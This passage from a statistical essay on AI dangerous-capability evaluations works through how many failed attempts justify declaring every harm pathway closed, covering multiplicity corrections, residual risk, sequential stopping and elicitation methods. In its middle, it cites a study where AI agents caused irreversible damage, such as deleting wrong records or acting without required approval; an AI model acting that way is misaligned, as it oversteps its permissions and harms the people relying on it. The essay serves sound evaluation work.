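For a single pathway, seven successes are enough to keep the probability of a false alarm below 5%. With 20 pathways, the evaluator gets 20 chances to see seven successes somewhere, and the probability rises to 43%. A Bonferroni correction allows only 0.25% per pathway, and this requires ten successes. (Nine would give 0.253%.)

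The correction makes open pathways harder to report. A pathway with twice the threshold rate produces the required ten successes only 7% of the time, so the evaluator will usually be unable to report it as open. This does not make a false all-clear more likely, as long as any success still blocks the all-clear. If there is at least one success but no pathway reaches ten, the evaluator can report neither that the capability is present nor that it is absent.

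### Choosing among the steps of a pathway

Each task in the running example covers a complete pathway. Suppose the evaluator instead tests the steps of a pathway separately and calls it blocked if any step appears unavailable. The pathway has four steps, and an attacker can repeat each one until it works, so a step counts as available if the model completes it in at least 5% of attempts. If the model completes each of the four steps exactly 5% of the time, the pathway is open.

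With 59 attempts per step, the model has a 5% chance of failing every attempt on any given step. If this happens on just one of the four steps, the evaluator closes the pathway by mistake, so the miss probability rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. If this is the only open pathway on the list, the probability of a false all-clear is also about 19%, which exceeds the 5% limit.

The evaluator can restore the limit by choosing one step before testing and using only its results. Otherwise, a Bonferroni correction for four steps requires 86 failures on a step instead of 59.

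Cut sets raise the same problem. The earlier example had three routes, A-B-C, A-D and E-C, and an evaluator could close them all by showing that A and C are out of reach. If the evaluator commits to {A, C} in advance, the probability of a false all-clear is at most 5%. But {A, E}, {C, D} and {B, D, E} are also cut sets. Suppose the evaluator waits for the results and uses whichever cut set works. A model that can do A, B and C, but never D or E, then gets a false all-clear if it fails by chance on any one of the steps it can do. If its success rate on each of them is 5%, the probability of a false all-clear is 14%.

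This problem disappears if the attacker has to complete the whole route in one run without repeating steps. The pathway is then open only if the success rates of its steps, each measured after the earlier steps have succeeded, multiply to at least 5%. If one rate is 5%, the others must be 100%. If two are equal and the rest are 100%, each of the two must be at least 22%, and the probability of 59 failures on either is less than one in a million. The overall miss probability therefore stays at or below 5%, even if the evaluator may use any step. Whether an attacker can retry a step thus affects the miss probability as well as the threshold.

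### Residual risk after an all-clear

Suppose that, before testing, the evaluator gives each pathway a 2% chance of being open, independently of the others. For simplicity, an open pathway has a success rate of exactly 5% and a closed one has a rate of zero. After 59 failures on a single pathway, the residual risk is

0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98) = 0.10%.

After an all-clear on 20 pathways, the residual risk is 1 − (1 − 0.00102)^20, or 2.0%. This is about 20 times the residual risk after an all-clear on one pathway, although the limit on the probability of a false all-clear is the same.

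There is no contradiction, because the two figures answer different questions. The probability of a false all-clear is calculated for a model that has an open pathway, and it tells us how often such a model passes. The residual risk is calculated for a model that has passed, and it tells us how often such a model has an open pathway. Imagine 100,000 models that match the evaluator's prior beliefs:

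| | One pathway on the list | Twenty pathways on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Models with an open pathway | 2,000 | 33,239 |
| Of these, models that get an all-clear | 100 | 1,376 |
| Models without an open pathway (all get an all-clear) | 98,000 | 66,761 |
| Share of models with an open pathway that get an all-clear | 5.0% | 4.1% |
| Share of all-clears that are false | 0.10% | 2.0% |

With 20 pathways, the test catches a slightly larger share of the dangerous models, because some of them have two or more open pathways. But about 17 times as many models are dangerous, so more dangerous models pass the test. Fewer harmless models pass.

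Lee (2023), in *Using Bayesian Statistics in Confirmatory Clinical Trials in the Regulatory Setting*, separates the two calculations by using two prior distributions. A "sampling prior" generates hypothetical trial results. To find the rate of false successes, the statistician can put all of this prior's weight on the boundary of the null hypothesis, just as the evaluator assumes a success rate of exactly 5%. The statistician combines a "fitting prior" with the observed results to calculate the probability that the drug works. Lee notes that companies often also have to calculate a Bayesian design's conventional error rates for the regulator.

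An evaluator could do the same by setting a limit on the residual risk and reporting the probability of a false all-clear. With the 2% priors, keeping the residual risk for the whole list below 1% requires 73 failures on each pathway. The probability of a false all-clear is then at most 2.4%, and this bound holds even if the priors are wrong.

The residual risk rises in this example because every added pathway has its own 2% chance of being open. Splitting one hazard into more pathways does not raise the residual risk. If the evaluator gives the whole list a 2% chance of containing an open pathway and divides that chance equally among 20 independent pathways, each has a prior of about 0.1%. The residual risk after an all-clear is then about 0.1%, the same as for the single pathway.

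Shortening the list of pathways does not make a model safer, though it can lower the residual risk, which covers only listed pathways. If the evaluator tested one of the 20 pathways and deleted the rest, the residual risk would be 0.1%, but the probability that at least one of the original 20 is open would be 32%. Testing all 20 would reduce that probability to 2%, so the safer procedure has the higher residual risk. Comparing residual risks across lists of different lengths can therefore be misleading.

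### Should the evaluator correct for the number of pathways?

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML workshop, 2026) treats a claim of absence much as the running example does, by testing whether the model's true success rate is below a safety threshold. It derives Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once.

If the evaluator wants a single all-clear for 20 pathways that has at most a 5% chance of being false, the Bonferroni correction is unnecessary. It would reduce that maximum to 0.25%, but roughly double the number of attempts needed and make false alarms more common. The model with a 0.1% success rate on every pathway would get an all-clear only 10% of the time, instead of 31%.

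The Simes test is a less strict alternative to Bonferroni for testing whether all *m* null hypotheses are true. It rejects if, for any *i*, the *i*-th smallest p-value is at most *i*α/*m*. In a test for absence, each null hypothesis is that a particular pathway is open. A Simes rejection therefore shows only that at least one pathway is closed, which is useless for an all-clear.

Statisticians have also used the Simes test to build procedures that judge each hypothesis separately. Hochberg's procedure, for example, rejects every null hypothesis if the largest p-value is at most α. After 59 failures on each of 20 pathways, every p-value is 4.85%, so Hochberg's procedure clears the whole list without extra attempts. It requires more than 59 failures only when some pathways do not pass and the evaluator wants to clear the others.

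Correcting is reasonable in that situation, or when the evaluator wants to clear some capabilities but not others. It also has a Bayesian justification. To keep the residual risk for 20 pathways at the 0.1% that applied to one, the evaluator must divide the miss probability by about 20, which again takes about 117 failures per pathway. But this justification assumes that each pathway adds an independent 2% chance of danger. An evaluator who corrects for this reason should state the priors instead of presenting the correction as a requirement of multiple testing.

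#### Rubin's three kinds of claim

Rubin (2021), in *When to adjust alpha during multiple testing*, argues that the need for a correction depends on the claim. He calls the "at least one" rule "disjunction testing" and the "all" rule "conjunction testing", and adds "individual testing", in which each result decides only its own hypothesis. Only disjunction testing needs a correction. By this classification, an evaluator should apply a correction when reporting that the capability is present under the any-pathway rule, but not when reporting an all-clear. The calculations above support both conclusions.

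Individual testing is more contentious. Rubin calculates that 20 separate tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of producing at least one error when every null hypothesis is true. He considers this figure irrelevant to any one of the 20 conclusions, because each still has a 5% error rate. His example is a cartoon in which scientists test jelly beans of 20 colours and find a link with acne only for the green ones. Rubin argues that the scientists may claim this link at the uncorrected 5% level, because they tested that hypothesis only once.

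Even if we accept this for jelly beans, an evaluator who reports that a capability is present still needs the correction. Announcing that the model can complete pathway 13 may be an individual claim. But if success on any other pathway would also have led to the verdict "capability present", that verdict is a disjunction, and Rubin's own rule requires a correction.

The argument is also incomplete when the developer adds safeguards only for some pathways. The developer then relies on the claim that every pathway without a safeguard is closed. Under the intersection-union argument, a conjunction like this needs no correction if the list of pathways is fixed in advance, but here the test results determine which pathways go without a safeguard. The claim can therefore be wrong 23% of the time even though each verdict has only a 5% miss probability. If the developer needs the claim to hold as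 a whole, a correction or a fixed ranking is justified.

Rubin adds that these error rates cover only random sampling error, not mistakes of theory or method. An evaluator with a limited budget may therefore gain more from fixing a faulty tool than from doubling the number of attempts with it.

#### The EMA's position on safety signals

Drug trials often record dozens of possible side effects, and researchers may test each one to flag those that need attention. EMEA calls adjusting for multiplicity "counterproductive" when many tests are used this way. The adjustment would reduce false signals but also hide real ones. EMEA also considers p-values of very limited value for side effects, because a substantial difference in a serious side effect is a concern whatever its p-value.

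The table of false alarms shows how much harm a correction could do in an AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator treats "capability absent" as the null hypothesis and wrongly reports absence whenever a pathway has fewer successes than required to show presence. If seven successes are required, the evaluator has a 62% chance of missing a pathway with a 10% success rate. Raising the requirement to ten, as the Bonferroni correction requires, increases that chance to 93%.

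But EMEA's advice concerns signals of possible harm, not proof of safety. If a sponsor makes a safety outcome part of the trial's formal claims, EMEA generally wants it treated like a primary measure of the drug's benefit. An all-clear is a formal claim of this sort, so the evaluator still has to control its error rate. It needs no correction for the number of pathways because the model must fail on every pathway to get an all-clear, not because the claim is about safety.

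For serious outcomes such as death, EMEA also suggests stating in the trial plan how large an increase in risk the trial can exclude with sufficiently high probability. In the running example, the threshold rate and the 59 attempts serve this purpose for each pathway.

E9, an international guideline on trial statistics that FDA publishes, is less categorical about safety signals. It says that adjusting for multiplicity is appropriate if researchers use hypothesis tests on safety data, but that missing a real harm is usually the greater concern. To show that there is no unacceptable difference in safety, it recommends confidence intervals over tests because they show how little a trial can reveal about rare events. An evaluator can follow this advice without correcting for the number of pathways. If all 59 attempts fail on each of the 20 pathways, the 95% upper confidence limit for the highest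 success rate is just under 5%.

When the EMA kept the word "counterproductive" in a draft of its revised guideline, the European drug industry federation, EFPIA, objected that false safety signals can also do damage, since they make a drug look worse than it is and may put its approval at risk. In its *Submission of comments on Guideline on multiplicity issues in clinical trials* (2017), EFPIA conceded that strict familywise control can mask risks. It proposed controlling the *false discovery rate* instead, the average share of false signals among all signals raised.

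AI developers could make the same complaint about false alarms, but controlling the false discovery rate would not help them much with the any-pathway verdict. If no pathway is open, every alarm is false, so a single alarm makes the share of false alarms 100%. The false discovery rate then equals the probability of at least one false alarm, and controlling it is just as demanding as controlling the familywise error rate. It is more lenient only if at least one pathway is open, when the capability is present anyway. The false discovery rate is more useful for choosing safeguards, where a developer may accept a few unnecessary ones to cover more of the open pathways.

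The EMA's advice fits the first response to a success on a hazard task. After a single success in 1,180 attempts, the evaluator should read the record of the attempt, check the scoring and investigate that pathway further, without correcting for the other 19 pathways. Reporting on statistical grounds that the capability is present is a stronger claim, and for that the evaluator should correct for having tested 20 pathways.

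## How much effort it takes to clear every pathway

In the running example, an all-clear takes 1,180 attempts because the model has to fail 59 times on each of 20 pathways. Finding an open pathway usually takes far fewer. Suppose that one pathway has a success rate of 20%, the others have a rate of zero, and the evaluator does not know which one is open. The evaluator makes one attempt on each pathway in turn, then repeats the cycle. The model needs five attempts on average to succeed on the open pathway, so the evaluator completes an average of four rounds and about half of another, which is 4 × 20 + 10.5, or about 90 attempts.

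An evaluator who made all 59 attempts on one pathway before starting the next would need about 566 attempts on average to see a success, nearly all of them on closed pathways that came earlier in the list. If the model never succeeds, this order and taking turns between pathways both require 1,180 attempts, so taking turns adds no effort unless switching between tasks is laborious.

One success rules out this all-clear, but it is weak evidence that the pathway is open. To confirm that it is, the evaluator can make 40 fresh attempts on that pathway and require five successes. A pathway just below the 5% threshold would meet this requirement 4.8% of the time, and one with a 20% success rate would meet it 92% of the time. The search and the confirmation together take about 130 attempts, roughly one-ninth as many as an all-clear. The evaluator does not have to correct for the other 19 pathways,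 because the fresh attempts test only one. A correction becomes necessary if the first pathway falls short and the evaluator then tries to confirm a second.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) reports a similar case, although it measured damage rather than capability. Khurdi ran AI agents on 20 customer-service and IT-management tasks and counted irreversible damage, such as deleting the wrong records or making a change without the required approval. Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable of the nine models, caused damage on only one task, in 5 of 32 runs. A single run of that task would have missed the problem 84% of the time. Khurdi ran the model only eight times on each of 14 other tasks. If we accept a 5% chance of missing a problem, eight clean runs rule out only damage rates above 31%. So although the experiment showed that one task was unsafe, it had far too few runs to show that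 the others were safe.

### One pathway or the sum of all of them

Kaufmann, Koolen and Garivier (2018), in *Sequential Test for the Lowest Mean*, derive a general form of this asymmetry. They consider several sources of random data and ask whether the lowest of their means, μ_min, lies below a threshold γ. The experimenter chooses which source to sample next and when to stop, and may give the wrong answer with probability at most δ. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that the average number of samples is at least *T* × *d*(δ, 1 − δ), where

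*T* = 1/*d*(μ_min, γ) if μ_min < γ,

*T* = Σᵢ 1/*d*(μᵢ, γ) if μ_min > γ.

For successes and failures, the function *d* is

*d*(*p*, *q*) = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

It measures how much evidence an attempt provides on average against a success rate of *q* when the true rate is *p*. The closer the two rates are, the less evidence each attempt provides.

An evaluator wants to know about the highest success rate, not the lowest. Counting failures instead of successes turns one problem into the other, because the pathway with the highest success rate has the lowest failure rate. With success rates *p*ᵢ, a maximum of *p*_max and a threshold rate of *p*₀, the result becomes

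*T* = 1/*d*(*p*_max, *p*₀) if *p*_max > *p*₀ (capability present),

*T* = Σᵢ 1/*d*(*p*ᵢ, *p*₀) if *p*_max < *p*₀ (capability absent).

The total effort is a sum over the pathways because an all-clear is wrong if any one of them is open. The evaluator has to collect enough evidence to rule out that pathway 1 is open, and this evidence does not help rule out pathway 2. To show that the capability is present, the evaluator only has to establish that one pathway is open.

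With an error probability of 5%, the factor *d*(δ, 1 − δ) is 2.65. If a model never succeeds, *d*(0, 0.05) is 0.0513, so each pathway requires at least 52 attempts on average, and all 20 together require at least 1,033. The running example requires slightly more, 1,180, because its rule always gives the all-clear to a model that never succeeds, while the formula allows errors in both directions. If one pathway has a 20% success rate, the minimum is 19 attempts on average.

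Closed pathways with success rates near the threshold take many more attempts to clear. A pathway with a 1% success rate needs at least 107 attempts, and one with a 4% rate needs about 2,350. An evaluator who ran enough attempts could clear both, but in practice a model with a 4% success rate on any pathway will rarely get an all-clear.

#### The cost of searching

The minimum of 19 attempts is too low for a real search, because it leaves out the attempts needed to find which pathway is open. Kaufmann and colleagues prove that even the best method that treats the options alike must try every option at least a certain number of times. But their formula for this number is useful only when δ is very small. With 20 pathways, it gives a positive number only if δ is below 1 in 16,000.

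Li and Cheung (2026), in *Closing the Gap on the Sample Complexity of 1-Identification*, study the same question for the highest mean. They show that when at least one option exceeds the threshold, the number of samples needed to confirm a good option grows as the tolerated error shrinks, but the number needed to find one does not depend on that error. When no option exceeds the threshold, every option needs more samples as the tolerated error shrinks. An evaluator who cuts the miss probability from 5% to 0.25% therefore roughly doubles the work on all 20 pathways, while finding a pathway with a 20% success rate still takes 90 attempts on average.

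The more pathways a model can use to cause harm, the fewer attempts it takes to identify the model as dangerous. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson (2019), in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms*, find that the number of samples needed to identify one good option grows with the total number of options divided by the number of good ones. If five of the 20 pathways had a 20% success rate, taking turns would produce the first success after about 19 attempts, compared with 90 if only one did.

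Taking turns is simple, but an evaluator can improve on it once some successes have appeared. Kaufmann and colleagues propose Murphy Sampling. Adapted to pathways, the method has the evaluator keep a probability distribution for each pathway's success rate and update it after every attempt. Before the next attempt, a computer draws a success rate for each pathway from these distributions, repeating the draw until at least one rate exceeds the threshold. The evaluator then tests the pathway with the highest rate in that draw. The attempts gradually concentrate on an open pathway if there is one, and otherwise spread across all the pathways in the proportions that minimise the total number of attempts.

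Kaufmann and colleagues prove this for the limit of very small error probabilities, but their simulations show that the limit can be a poor approximation at moderate ones. Murphy Sampling also saves no attempts in reaching the running example's all-clear. As long as every attempt fails, 20 pathways with the same prior distribution look alike, so the method spreads its attempts about equally.

### Stricter requirements

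An evaluator may want more than a 5% limit on false all-clears. The next table shows how much effort several plans take. Each plan sets in advance how many successes a pathway may have and still pass. The last two columns give the probability of an all-clear for a harmless model with the same low success rate on every pathway.

| Successes allowed per pathway | Miss probability per pathway | Attempts per pathway | Attempts in total | All-clear if every rate is 0.1% | All-clear if every rate is 1% |
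|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 59 | 1,180 | 31% | Under 0.01% |
| 0 | 0.25% | 117 | 2,340 | 10% | Under 0.01% |
| 1 | 5% | 93 | 1,860 | 92% | 0.4% |
| 1 | 0.25% | 161 | 3,220 | 79% | Under 0.01% |
| 6 | 5% | 234 | 4,680 | Over 99.9% | 82% |

The Bonferroni correction divides the miss probability by 20, which requires another 1,160 attempts. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends lenient corrections in studies of whether AI helps people cause harm, because strict ones can hide real risks. A strict correction cannot hide a risk when the null hypothesis is "capability present", because it makes that hypothesis harder to reject.

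Allowing one success per pathway is a better use of money if the main problem is stray successes. It takes 680 more attempts than the original plan and raises the pass rate of the model with a 0.1% success rate from 31% to 92%. The statistical guarantee is the same, since one success in 93 attempts rules out a 5% rate as firmly as none in 59. However, a model could succeed 20 times, once on each pathway, and still get an all-clear. The guarantee covers only the threshold the evaluator chose, so if 20 successes seem alarming, that threshold is probably too high.

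Lowering the threshold greatly increases the number of attempts needed. At a threshold of 1%, the original plan needs 299 attempts per pathway, or 5,980 in total. Halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of attempts, whereas halving the miss probability adds only about 14 per pathway at a 5% threshold. Evaluators with a fixed number of attempts can therefore be strict about the miss probability, but they need a good reason for each reduction in the threshold.

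### Dividing the attempts among pathways

The plans in the table treat all pathways alike, although some are more likely to be open than others. An evaluator who wants to limit the residual risk and is willing to state prior probabilities can divide the effort better.

Let *o*ᵢ be the prior odds that pathway *i* is open, meaning the probability that it is open divided by the probability that it is closed. As in the earlier calculations, an open pathway has a success rate of exactly *p*₀ and a closed one has a rate of zero. After *n*ᵢ failures, the odds have fallen to

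*r*ᵢ = *o*ᵢ(1 − *p*₀)^*n*ᵢ.

When these odds are small, the residual risk for the whole list is approximately their sum. The evaluator wants to reduce this sum to a budget *R* with as few attempts as possible.

With a 5% threshold, one more failure on a pathway removes 5% of its *r*ᵢ. The next attempt therefore reduces the sum most on the pathway with the largest *r*ᵢ. If one pathway contributed clearly more than another, the evaluator could lower the residual risk at no cost by moving an attempt from the smaller contributor to the larger. The cheapest plan is the one where no such move helps, which means that all *m* pathways contribute equally, apart from rounding. Setting each *r*ᵢ to *R*/*m* gives

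*n*ᵢ = ln(*m* *o*ᵢ/*R*) / −ln(1 − *p*₀).

Suppose four of the 20 pathways each have an 8% chance of being open and the other 16 each have a 0.5% chance. The average is still 2%. An evaluator who makes the same number of attempts on each pathway needs 74 per pathway, or 1,480 in total, to bring the residual risk below 1%. The plan that needs the fewest attempts uses 101 on each of the four likelier pathways and 45 on each of the rest, for a total of 1,124.

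This saving depends on the priors. A pathway with only 45 attempts has a miss probability of 9.9%, so the plan no longer keeps false all-clears to 5% for someone who rejects the evaluator's priors. A compromise is to make at least 59 attempts on every pathway and use the priors only to distribute the extra ones. In the example, this takes 79 attempts on each of the four likelier pathways and 59 on each of the others, or 1,260 in total. It meets both limits and still takes fewer attempts than the equal division. The minimum also ensures that every pathway is tested, whereas the formula alone assigns no attempts to a pathway whose prior odds are already below *R*/*m*.

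The method also works when pathways differ in harm or in cost per attempt. If the budget limits expected harm instead of probability, *r*ᵢ times the harm that pathway could cause should be equal across pathways. A pathway with ten times the potential harm, or ten times the odds, then needs about 45 more attempts at a 5% threshold. If an attempt on one pathway costs ten times as much as on the others, the cheapest plan has ten times as much residual risk on that pathway, which saves about 45 attempts.

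Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, reach a similar compromise between likelihood and severity, recommending that investment be balanced between tests near the current frontier of AI capabilities and tests for more severe dangers. But their model places all dangers on a single scale and assumes that any test up to a system's own level can catch it, so tests at lower levels also help detect more dangerous systems. Separate pathways to harm need not be ordered this way, and an evaluator who assumes without evidence that they are will test too few of them.

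Even with accurate priors, the formula overstates what failures show if closed pathways have success rates above zero. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares a harmful rate of 1% with an acceptable rate of 0.5%. Reducing the odds of the harmful rate tenfold takes 458 straight failures, compared with 229 if the acceptable rate were zero. Evaluators who expect some harmless models to succeed occasionally should budget for more attempts.

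### Stopping early on a single pathway

In the *sequential probability ratio test* (SPRT), the evaluator checks the results after every attempt instead of fixing the number of attempts in advance. The evaluator chooses two success rates to distinguish, say 5% for an open pathway and 1% for a harmless one, and calculates how much more probable the results so far are under the first rate than under the second. This ratio starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 5 (0.05/0.01), and each failure multiplies it by 0.96 (0.95/0.99). The evaluator clears the pathway if the ratio falls to 1/19, reports it as open if the ratio rises to 19, and otherwise continues. These limits keep both error probabilities to about 5%.

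Accendo Reliability, a website for reliability engineers, shows the same test for batches of goods as two parallel lines on a chart. The inspector plots the number of defects against the number of items inspected and stops when the plot crosses either line. At the lower line, the evaluator clears the pathway, which takes 72 attempts if all of them fail and about 40 more for each success. At the upper line, the evaluator reports the pathway as open, which happens after two successes in the first 8 attempts or three in the first 48.

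A plan with a fixed number of attempts and the same error limits needs 181 attempts and allows up to four successes. If the true success rate is 1%, the sequential test needs about 113 attempts on average, or 38% fewer. The reduction is larger across the whole list. To give a model with a 1% success rate on all 20 pathways about a 95% chance of an all-clear, a fixed plan needs 286 attempts per pathway, or 5,720 in total. The sequential test gives the same chance if the evaluator raises its upper limit from 19 to 380, and it then needs about 2,420 attempts in total on average, or 58% fewer.

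The saving largely disappears if the true rate is between the two chosen rates, because the evidence favours neither. With the higher limit, a pathway with a 2.5% success rate takes about as many attempts on average as the fixed plan, and individual runs can take many more. The test limits false alarms only for rates of 1% or less, so it will often report a pathway with a 4% rate as open.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi base a procedure for claims of absence on the SPRT. They report that it gives the same guarantees as a fixed test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. This is close to the 38% saving in the example, but that saving isn't possible compared with the plan of 59 straight failures. If an evaluator cleared a pathway after only 58 straight failures, a model with a 5% success rate would pass more than 5% of the time, regardless of what the rule did after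 a success. For a model that never succeeds, the SPRT in the example requires 72 attempts per pathway, compared with 59 under that plan.

With the 59-attempt plan, early stopping saves effort only when an attempt succeeds, because one success rules out an all-clear and the evaluator may then stop. If a model has a 0.1% success rate on every pathway, the evaluation takes 693 attempts on average instead of 1,180. An evaluation that ends in an all-clear still takes all 1,180.

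Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also applied their methods to published results and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting that a capability was absent had too little statistical power for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Sequential testing would not have fixed this problem, because the evaluations needed more attempts.

#### Stopping when the estimate is precise

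Some newer methods have a different goal and stop once an estimate is precise. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from AISI that stops sampling once the plausible range for a success rate is narrow enough (5 percentage points in the paper's experiments) or has almost stopped shrinking. In nine test settings, the software cut 57% to 97% of the roughly 2,000 planned trials and changed the scores very little.

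Pilditch recognises that such a rule could stop before a rare success appears, so the software treats the range as five times its actual width when the estimated success rate is below 1%. In a simplified calculation where all success rates are equally plausible at first, about 80 straight failures narrow a 97% range to 5 points, but narrowing it to 1 point, as the adjustment requires, takes more than 400. The savings in the nine settings are little guide to this situation, because the lowest success rate among them was about 5% and the adjustment, which Pilditch tested separately, never came into play.

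*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) likewise finds that estimated failure rates stabilise after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. A stable estimate is not enough for an all-clear. A model with a 5% success rate has a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row and an 8% chance of failing 50, and its estimated success rate would stay at zero throughout either run.

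Any adaptive rule also makes an evaluation harder to reproduce. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that the stopping point can vary from run to run and that users must set criteria such as acceptable margins themselves.

### Any pathway by any method

A pathway's success rate depends on the elicitation method, although this section has so far given each pathway a single rate. An attacker can choose the method as well as the pathway, so a pathway is open if the model reaches the threshold with at least one method available to the attacker. The evaluator therefore has to clear every cell of a grid with pathways as rows and methods as columns.

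Suppose there are three improvements to the basic set-up: better tools, fine-tuning and a larger computing budget. Each can be present or absent, which gives eight methods. With 20 pathways, there are 160 combinations of method and pathway, and 59 attempts at each come to 9,440. Pilditch notes that a single task in some benchmarks for AI agents uses hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens. At $200 per attempt, clearing all 20 pathways with one method would cost $236,000, and clearing them with all eight would cost almost $1.9 million.

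The larger grid needs no correction for multiple testing, for the same reason that a longer list of pathways needs none. It takes more effort only because there are more cells to test.

Spreading the original 59 attempts on each pathway over all eight methods would take much less effort, but it would test the wrong claim. Each method would get only seven or eight attempts. If just one method opened the pathway, with a success rate of 5%, the evaluation would miss it more than 65% of the time. Fifty-nine failures would put an upper bound on the average success rate across the methods, which is the rate for an attacker who picks a method at random. A competent attacker will look for the best one.

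#### Testing only the best method

The evaluator can skip most of the grid if one method is at least as good as the others on every pathway. If better tools, fine-tuning and more computing power never reduce performance, the evaluator needs to test only the method that combines all three, and the total returns to 1,180 attempts. Under METR's guidelines, which follow this approach, evaluators should use the highest-performing version of the model and its supporting software, either by running several versions or by testing a few and explaining why they expect these to do best.

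But the same guidelines describe improvements that help on some tasks and hurt on others. For example, an agent that checks every step carefully makes fewer mistakes but may run out of its token budget before finishing. The best method on average may therefore be a poor one for a particular pathway. If the evaluator uses 800 attempts to compare the eight methods on practice tasks and then tests only the winner, the total is 1,980 attempts, about a fifth of the number in the full grid. However, the all-clear then depends on the assumption that the winner is best for every pathway.

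The rule for dividing attempts can help an evaluator decide when to test another method. Suppose the model has failed 59 times on a pathway with the winning method, and the evaluator still thinks there is a 1% chance that one of the other seven would open it. Further attempts with the winning method would not reduce that 1%. The evaluator should switch to the other methods first on the pathways where this chance, weighted by the possible harm, is greatest.

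Reducing the number of rows also helps. Suppose two shared steps form a cut set, meaning that each of the 20 pathways requires at least one of them. If the evaluator commits to these steps in advance, each method needs 118 attempts instead of 1,180, and the eight-method grid needs 944.

#### Better methods can make failures more informative

Kaur points out that an observed success rate always depends on the elicitation procedure, scoring rule, threat model and sampling method as well as the model. How much evidence a failure provides therefore depends on how often the procedure would succeed with a dangerous model and with a safe one. In an illustrative calculation, a single failure of a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time with a dangerous model and 10% of the time with a safe one provides as much evidence as about 4,400 failures on a conventional benchmark for a rare harm.

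An evaluator can use this to save attempts. Suppose a better method raises the success rate on any open pathway from 5% to at least 50%. The probability of five straight failures on an open pathway is then at most about 3%, so 100 attempts would be enough to clear all 20 pathways. But it is hard to show that the method is this good, and a trial on password-locked models can show it only partly.

The method must also leave the model to solve the task itself. If a prompt contains most of the solution, even a harmless model will succeed, and the evaluator learns nothing about what the model can do alone. Kaur shows that a procedure with a 90% success rate on both dangerous and safe models provides no evidence about whether a model is dangerous.

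No number of attempts covers methods the evaluator has not tried. METR therefore asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests that another team later try to do so. The declaration rests on the evaluators' judgement and has no error probability. If the other team finds a better method, the grid gains a column, and clearing it can take another 1,180 attempts.

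## Correlated pathways and pooled scores

Clearing 20 pathways takes 1,180 attempts because failures on one pathway do not count towards another. A model that has failed 59 times to break into a web server is probably not much good at breaking into a mail server either, so an evaluator may want to test the second pathway less. Whether this is safe depends on why results on different pathways tend to agree.

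### Three sources of correlation

Results can agree across pathways because the pathways require the same ability. They can also agree because the same faulty grader scores every attempt, or because the evaluator uses the same prompts and tools for every pathway, so that one weakness in the elicitation lowers every success rate.

The table compares these cases for the running example. Without correlation, each pathway has an independent 2% chance of being open. For shared ability, suppose that 10% of models are strong and that each pathway has a 20% chance of being open to a strong model. Other models have no open pathways, so the average chance for each pathway is still 2%. The last two columns use independent pathways again, but each adds a 10% chance of a fault that affects all of them. In one, the fault causes every success to be recorded as a failure. In the other, it makes the grader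 pass one failed attempt in ten.

| | No correlation | Shared ability | Shared fault that hides successes | Shared fault that invents successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False all-clear if one pathway is open | 5% | 5% | 14% | 4.4% |
| False all-clear if five pathways are open | Under 1 in a million | Under 1 in a million | 10% | Under 1 in a million |
| No all-clear for a harmless model (0.1% on every pathway) | 69% | 69% | 62% | 72% |
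| Residual risk after an all-clear | 2.0% | 0.03% | 6.4% | 2.0% |

Shared ability does not change how the test performs on a given model, so the first three rows stay the same. But it greatly reduces the residual risk. A strong model has four open pathways on average and is unlikely to fail on all of them by chance, so failures on 19 pathways are evidence that the 20th is closed too. Of the three sources, only shared ability can justify less testing. Whether it does depends on the evaluator's beliefs about which models exist, because a model with one isolated ability still gets a false all-clear 5% of the time.

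A weakness in the elicitation can hide a model's successes. The 5% limit on false all-clears holds under any correlation between pathways, but only if each pathway's test misses an open pathway at most 5% of the time. A weakness shared by the tests violates this condition. It also makes the tests fail together, so a model with many open pathways is no longer more likely to be caught. More attempts with the same set-up hardly help, since even an unlimited number would leave a residual risk of 4.7%.

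A grader that rejects valid solutions has the same effect as a broken tool, while one that accepts invalid solutions causes false alarms. Sharing a grader across pathways makes this second fault less likely to occur. If each pathway had its own grader, each with a 10% chance of this fault, at least one would be faulty 88% of the time, compared with 10% for a single shared grader. But a faulty shared grader produces about six apparent successes on every pathway, which looks like a broad capability. Success on many pathways is therefore weak confirmation until the evaluator has checked some of the attempts in another way.

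Attempts on the same pathway can be correlated too. Kaur notes that evaluators often write test prompts from a small number of templates. Responses to prompts from the same template tend to agree, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent attempts. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts on each of six variants of a task, and the results within a variant have a correlation of 0.1. If the average success rate is 5%, a standard model for clustered data gives about a 12% chance that the model fails all 60 attempts, compared with 4.6% if the attempts were independent. The evaluator then needs more variants rather than more runs of the same ones.

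### Why an average hides an open pathway

Suppose a model attempts each of 20 pathways 59 times, succeeding 3 times on one pathway and never on the others. Its average success rate is 3/1,180, or 0.25%, which is one-twentieth of the 5% threshold. But its success rate on the one pathway is 5.1%, just above the threshold, and an attacker needs only one pathway.

The average also depends on how many closed pathways the evaluator lists. With 20 pathways, a model that always succeeded on one and never on the rest would average 5%. An average below 5% is therefore compatible with almost any success rate on a single pathway.

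An evaluator could correct for this by lowering the threshold for the average. If any of the 20 pathways has a success rate of at least 5%, the average must be at least 5%/20, or 0.25%. Excluding an average that high takes 1,197 straight failures if the evaluator picks a pathway at random for each attempt. This is slightly more than the 1,180 attempts needed to test each pathway separately, so pooling saves no attempts.

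### Basket trials

Statisticians have less crude ways to combine results. A *basket trial* tests one drug in several types of tumour that share a feature such as a genetic mutation. A trial can recruit only a few patients with some rare tumour types, so statisticians would like to use the results from the other types, or "baskets", as well.

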